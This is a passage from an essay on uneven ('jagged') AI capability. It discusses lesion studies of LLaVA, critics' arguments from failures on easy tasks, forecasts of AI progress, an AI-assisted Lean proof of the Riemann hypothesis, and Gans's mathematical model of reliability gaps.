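The paper counts six matches out of eight categories, but one category is the correct answer, so five of the seven types of error matched. The last two rows were not statistically significant. Every prediction that Yang and colleagues had committed to came true, which they take as evidence that people have a separate stage for sounds.

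The 95% intervals for errors of meaning (0.17 to 0.46) and errors of sound (−0.04 to 0.26) overlap, so the contrast between them is less sharp than it looks. Several of the matches could also arise because the same pictures are hard for both patients and the model. A picture that nearly everyone names correctly produces few errors of any type, so shared difficulty would make the rates of several error types rise and fall together. Yang and colleagues explain the match on similar-sounding made-up words this way.

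Comparing only the most common error on each picture removes much of this effect, and the resemblance then largely disappears. On many pictures, both the patients and the model most often gave no answer. On the rest, the patients' most common error never matched the model's. Patients shown a stethoscope mostly produced made-up words, while the model mostly gave words related in meaning.

A more serious problem is that the main result depends on a detail of how Yang and colleagues ran the experiment, and they have not yet identified that detail. In the supplement, they also damaged four smaller models, using different software. Pictures that were hard for patients tended to be hard for these models too, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.27, but only one or two of the eight categories matched. When they ran the original model with the second software, it also matched on only one or two. The 50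 repetitions agreed almost perfectly, but only the random numbers differed between them, so they can't rule out this problem.

### What the damage revealed about the model

The study was mainly about people, but it also tested LLaVA before any damage. The pictures that the intact model named correctly correlated only weakly with those that patients named correctly (0.13). It failed to name a ball, an iron and a rake, which patients named fairly well, largely because it misread the pictures. So the damage created the resemblance to aphasia, and we shouldn't interpret an intact model's errors as we would a stroke patient's.

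The type of error LLaVA made when damaged depended more on how severe the disruption was than on which part was damaged, which is what neuropsychologists hope to learn from errors. Yang and colleagues measured how evenly the damaged model spread its probability over possible answers. When one answer was far ahead, it was usually right. As the probabilities evened out, the model began to produce related words, and when they were nearly equal it produced made-up words or nothing. This order was the same for damage to early, middle and late layers. Early damage moved the model further through this order because more of the later processing depended on the damaged layer.

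One quantity, how even the probabilities are, thus accounts for much of the change from one type of error to another. Two damaged copies of a model might make quite different errors only because the damage disrupted one more than the other, as in Shallice's resource artefacts. Someone who saw only their answers could easily conclude that they had lost different abilities.

### What interventions can answer

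Hanna and colleagues tested directly whether abilities share parts of a model, which correlations between scores can't show. They found that grammar and simple reasoning tasks share a core set of connections but otherwise use mostly different ones. This is good evidence that a model can fail at one such task without failing at the others, at least for small models and simple tasks.

Deliberate damage can also mislead researchers in ways that test scores don't. Setting units to zero may break the whole network, and heavy noise may produce errors that the intact model would never make. A convincing experiment would produce a double dissociation, for example between counting and arithmetic, in two damaged copies of the same model. Researchers would still need to check that the two losses weren't different degrees of the same disruption.

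None of this work explains why a leading model of late 2026 miscounts a row of mugs. The methods need full access to a network's weights, which outside researchers don't have for models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Computing power is also a limit, and Hanna and colleagues could not study models with more than 8 billion parameters on the computers they had. For closed models, researchers can change the input instead, as when added text helped GPT-5 succeed on the box test. That experiment distinguishes a model that can't do the task from one that can't read the picture, though it doesn't identify a faulty part.

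## Do failures on easy tasks predict what a model can do elsewhere?

Outside researchers can check how earlier predictions turned out, though they can't look inside a leading model to see which abilities use the same mechanisms as counting. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, critics have repeatedly found an easy task that models fail and concluded that some important ability was out of reach.

The simplest form of the argument is that a generally intelligent system would not fail at X, this model fails at X, and so it isn't generally intelligent. The logic is valid, so the argument depends on the first premise. If "generally intelligent" means having abilities as even across tasks as a person's, the premise is nearly true by definition, but we can then infer very little from the conclusion about what the model can do. If the term means being able to solve many kinds of hard problem, the premise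 is a factual claim that could be false.

### Why critics take odd failures seriously

In *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell, one of the two researchers behind the shuffled-alphabet analogies, argues that strange failures have persisted as models improved, and that they cast doubt on the successes. Her example is a 2018 neural network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often included one. Its correct answers were therefore partly right for the wrong reason. An odd failure can sometimes reveal this kind of problem when a good score can't.

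Mitchell also writes that one skill in a person often predicts similar skills, and that this is not true of AI. The claim is wrong about test scores, because scores on different tests correlate even more closely among language models than among people. It holds up much better for single tasks that look similar to us. On the chemistry test, the questions that students found hard did not predict which ones the chatbots missed.

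François Chollet designs tests of how well AI systems handle new problems. "AI does not have general intelligence," he says in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026). "What it has is a lot of different skills." In March 2026 he released ARC-AGI-3, a set of hundreds of game-like puzzles that come with no instructions. An average person can solve all of them without training, but Chollet and the ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, found that the leading systems mastered none. For Chollet, then, a mistake on an easy task, such as miscounting a row of mugs, would matter only as a sign that a system cannot pick up something new.

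Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained the unevenness in a similar way in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing." He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. We would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first, to an even greater degree. He suspects that developers make this worse by choosing training tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to pass.

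Sutskever accepts that people seem to learn vision and movement fast only because evolution prepared them. He rejects this explanation for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. He also thinks models can learn to generalise better, because people already do it. His claim is about how much practice a model needs, and it doesn't limit how good a model can become at something it has practised enough.

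### Two replies

Alan Turing answered an early version of the argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Mathematicians had shown that any computer of a certain kind must answer some questions wrongly or not at all, and some people took this as proof that machines are inferior to minds. Turing replied that people give wrong answers too often to be "very pleased at such evidence of fallibility" in machines. He added that outwitting one machine doesn't show superiority over all machines, since another might answer the same question correctly. He also didn't want to penalise a machine for doing badly at beauty contests, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. One of the paper's sample answers gives the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 as 105,621, but the correct total is 105,721.

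This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a single error is enough to judge a model's general capability, but it doesn't answer Mitchell's complaint that models err where people don't expect them to.

The other reply is that odd failures are local and temporary. Metz reports that many weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 had disappeared by April 2026, and quotes the economist Alex Imas saying that "the valleys in the technology are closing." Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics name something AI can't do, then, once AI does it, deny that it ever mattered and name something else.

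Aaronson's complaint is fair when aimed at people who never say what would change their minds, but it doesn't fit Chollet, who publishes a test before models can pass it. New examples of failure keep appearing partly because millions of people use these models and the funniest failures spread. As long as models make any errors, somebody will find a ridiculous one, so another example is almost no evidence about how capable the models are. How hard people have to search for one would be better evidence.

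### What happened to four famous failures

Between 2022 and 2025, people cited the four failures below as signs of deeper problems. Success on the famous example of each task needs checking against new versions. If models fail those, developers may have trained them on the famous example.

Mitchell cites Apple's kiwi problem, from a test in which adding irrelevant remarks to math questions lowered models' scores. A rerun in March 2026 used new remarks that the models could not have been trained on, and the truly irrelevant ones barely lowered scores. Ambiguous questions probably caused part of the original drop, so this failure was always a weak basis for predicting what models can do elsewhere.

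When models miscounted the r's in "strawberry", many people treated the error as proof that models don't think. By 2026, strong models still had trouble copying long strings of two symbols, another task that depends on exact characters. So a weakness remained, but it was closely related to the original one.

The altered surgeon riddle is the best evidence for the critics' claim that models match familiar patterns rather than respond to the question asked. Two years later, chatbots made the same kind of mistake on a different subject when they told users to walk to the car wash, and Metz describes them giving the same bad advice about a car repair shop. Even if developers had fixed the riddle by then, they had not removed the tendency behind it.

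A fourth case is Chollet's own earlier test, ARC-AGI-1, which consists of visual puzzles in which the test taker works out a rule from a few examples. Its supporters saw low scores as a sign that models couldn't adapt to new problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well below the human average, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above it. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the leading systems failed again. This supports Chollet's view that doing well on one kind of puzzle is a skill, not a general ability to learn. But the new test also removed the instructions and required exploration, so a model could have become better at adapting and still have failed the harder test.

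The record is therefore mixed. One failure was partly an artefact of the test, later models made an error similar to another, and the tendency behind the surgeon riddle failure reappeared in a question about a car wash. None of the four failures is much help in predicting how well models would do at difficult work.

### What models achieved in the meantime

In June 2025, many readers took Apple's Tower of Hanoi results as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. That summer, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In April 2026, Metz still described AI systems as poor at generating new ideas and at tasks they had not seen before. By October, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

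Benjamin Todd, who writes about the pace of AI progress, compared old forecasts, including his own, with what happened. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hundreds of problems, from undergraduate to research level, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
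| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers); 7% chance by December 2027 (Todd) | 2026 |
| Large effects on the economy and jobs | none yet (most forecasters) | none yet |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most. For open problems, he had expected a bigger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. The table shows that people underestimated progress in mathematics, but not that they did so because of failures on easy tasks. Todd, for example, blames his own errors partly on doubting that a recent speed-up would last.

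A model's results on hard tasks are better evidence of what it can do there than its failures on easy ones. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues wrote 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics, so models could not have seen the answers. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and run its own scripts, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each. Yet its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still fails some easy picture tasks every time.

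On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge describes "working with Claude" to discover the proof. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

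The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles and that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several independent programs then checked the proof. A proof that passes these checks is correct however the model found it, unlike a benchmark score, which can be high for the wrong reason, as in Mitchell's argument about rulers in photographs. Claude also could not have memorised the proof, because no earlier proof existed.

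Three months earlier, Claude had tried the same problem and failed. Anthropic described the attempt and a smaller new result it produced. So even a failure on the same task was a poor guide to what people working with Claude could do by November.

### A ceiling or a lack of reliability?

People who argue from failures on easy tasks often predict both that a model which makes such errors can't reach the highest level at anything demanding and that it will be unreliable on unfamiliar work. The achievements of 2026 refute the first prediction as a general rule, at least for mathematics and calculations in physics, but they don't refute the second.

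A system can be unreliable and still solve famous problems if something can check its work. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, and a program can tell when it has succeeded. After 500 tries, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

Someone who asks the same model once and can't check the answer has a 99% chance of getting a wrong one. These figures are invented and are not an estimate of how often Claude's attempts failed. But they illustrate why a model's best results are a poor guide to how far to trust its next answer.

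Alpöge's project shows a contrast of this kind, because a computer can check a proof in Lean but no program can check whether an explanation makes sense to a mathematician. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop."

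Checking answers also matters during training. Metz explains that developers improve models by having them work through thousands of problems and reinforcing the methods that lead to right answers. This works well in mathematics and programming, where right and wrong are clear, and less well in creative writing or philosophy. Models' highest achievements have come in fields with clear answers, so there may still be a limit to what they can do in other fields. Chandra and colleagues discuss why AI agents have not led any breakthroughs in theoretical physics even though they calculate almost perfectly. Research requires choosing questions as well as answering precise ones.

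Data from inside AI companies support the prediction of unreliability more directly. OpenAI found that coding agents still perform unevenly on the company's own research work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

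*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with estimates based on benchmarks. Both give the length of the longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need to do it. The benchmark-based estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

Unfamiliarity may not explain all of this very large gap. A benchmark task usually comes with a full description and a clear test of success. A task inside a company may depend on old code, unwritten habits and a colleague's half-finished plan, which would make it hard for a skilled outsider too. People may also have measured the length of the two sets of tasks differently.

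Nobody has shown that failures on easy tasks predict unreliability in messy professional work. Researchers would have to test many models on both, and check whether the models that miss more easy items also do worse at the work than their overall level would suggest. Without such a study, the best guide is the cause of a failure on an easy task. A tendency to answer the familiar version of a question should also cause errors in unfamiliar work, but trouble with overlapping objects in a picture shouldn't affect a written task. Where researchers have rated what each task demands, they can use those ratings to predict errors on unfamiliar benchmarks, which is better than extrapolating from one mistake.

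### How people extrapolate from a model's answers

Users usually decide what to give a model by seeing it get a few things right or wrong and guessing the rest. In 2024, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, in which people saw how a model had answered one question and judged how it would do on another. People's guesses followed consistent patterns that a program could learn to predict, but models' performance didn't always fit those patterns. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

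This sounds impossible, but it follows from which tasks people hand over. The figures here are invented:

| Invented model | Simple letters correct | Contracts correct | What users give it | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 99% | 40% | 100 letters | 1 |
| Stronger | 99.5% | 95% | 100 letters and 100 contracts | 5.5 |

The stronger model is better at writing both letters and contracts. Users soon see the weaker one ruin a contract, so they use it only for letters. They see the stronger one write several good contracts and stop checking them. If each correct document adds 1 point and each mistake subtracts 30, users gain 69 points from the weaker model and only 29.5 from the stronger one. The stronger model would be worth more if its users knew to check the contracts.

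Failures on easy tasks can also lead people to underestimate a model. A lawyer who sees a model miscount letters may refuse to use it for contracts that it would handle well. People are just as tempted to overgeneralise from success on a hard problem. They may assume that a model that can prove a theorem can be trusted with a shopping list, because that is true of people, but it may not be true of models.

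### An economic model of uneven reliability

How far should one failure lower our expectations of similar tasks? The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a mathematical way to think about this. Imagine all tasks arranged along a line, with similar tasks close together. The model knows the right answer at certain points, scattered at random, and estimates the answers in between. The true answer wanders unpredictably between known points (technically, it follows a Brownian motion), so estimates get worse further from a known point. For a task at position x in the gap between known points a and b, the expected squared error is:

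σ²(x) = (x − a) × (b − x) ÷ (b − a)

The error is 0.5 in the middle of a gap 2 units long and 2 in the middle of a gap 8 units long. In the longer gap, it is only 0.875 at 1 unit from the edge. Reliability therefore varies a lot between neighbouring tasks, although nothing in the model is broken.

The user's difficulty is not knowing where the gaps are. Gans compares the situation to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres in equal numbers. The average span is 5 metres long. But somebody crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span they experience is:

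0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A user who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would wrongly accept the bridge based on the first figure. The effect is stronger when the points are scattered randomly, because the gap around a randomly chosen task is then, on average, twice the average gap.

Gans also works out when it makes sense to use such a model without knowing its weak spots. Let the value of using it on a task be 1 − σ²(x) ÷ q, where a lower q means that mistakes matter more, and let the value of not using it be 0. If there are λ known points per unit of length, using the model blindly pays on average only if:

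q ≥ 1 ÷ (3λ)

Doubling the number of known points halves this threshold, so a better model becomes worth using for riskier work. But its reliability stays just as uneven in relative terms. On the bridge, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and the user still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. This would explain how benchmark scores can rise while users keep running into surprising failures. Knowing where the gaps are also helps, because a user can then rely on the model for some tasks even when using it for everything would be a mistake. Gans finds that users are slow to learn where the gaps are if tasks differ in many ways.

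The warning about averages applies only to benchmarks that give every gap equal weight. A benchmark drawn at random from the tasks users bring would already give longer gaps more weight. Developers train language models most on what users ask for, but in the model of gaps, known points are scattered without regard to demand. That simplification probably makes users' experience look worse than it is.

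The same assumptions give an answer about single failures. Errors in different gaps are unrelated, so a failure is informative about another task only if both lie in the same gap. The chance that no known point separates two tasks a distance d apart is:

e^(−λ × d)

If the gaps average 1 unit, two tasks half a unit apart have a 61% chance of sharing a gap, and two tasks 3 units apart have a 5% chance. With twice as many known points, these chances fall to 37% and about 0.2%. All of these chances are somewhat higher after a failure, because failures are more common in long gaps. So as a model improves, each failure should lower our expectations over a smaller range of tasks.

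This holds only if each gap has its own cause. Real models also have weaknesses that can cause failures in tasks that look nothing alike, such as a tendency to answer a familiar question instead of the one asked. It is also hard to judge which tasks are "near" each other. A question about a car wash and one about a surgeon seem unrelated to a person, yet models make the same mistake on both, while they can get different results on two almost identical pictures of mugs. To find out how far a particular failure extends, one has to test the model on tasks ranging from similar to very different, including some that share only the suspected cause.
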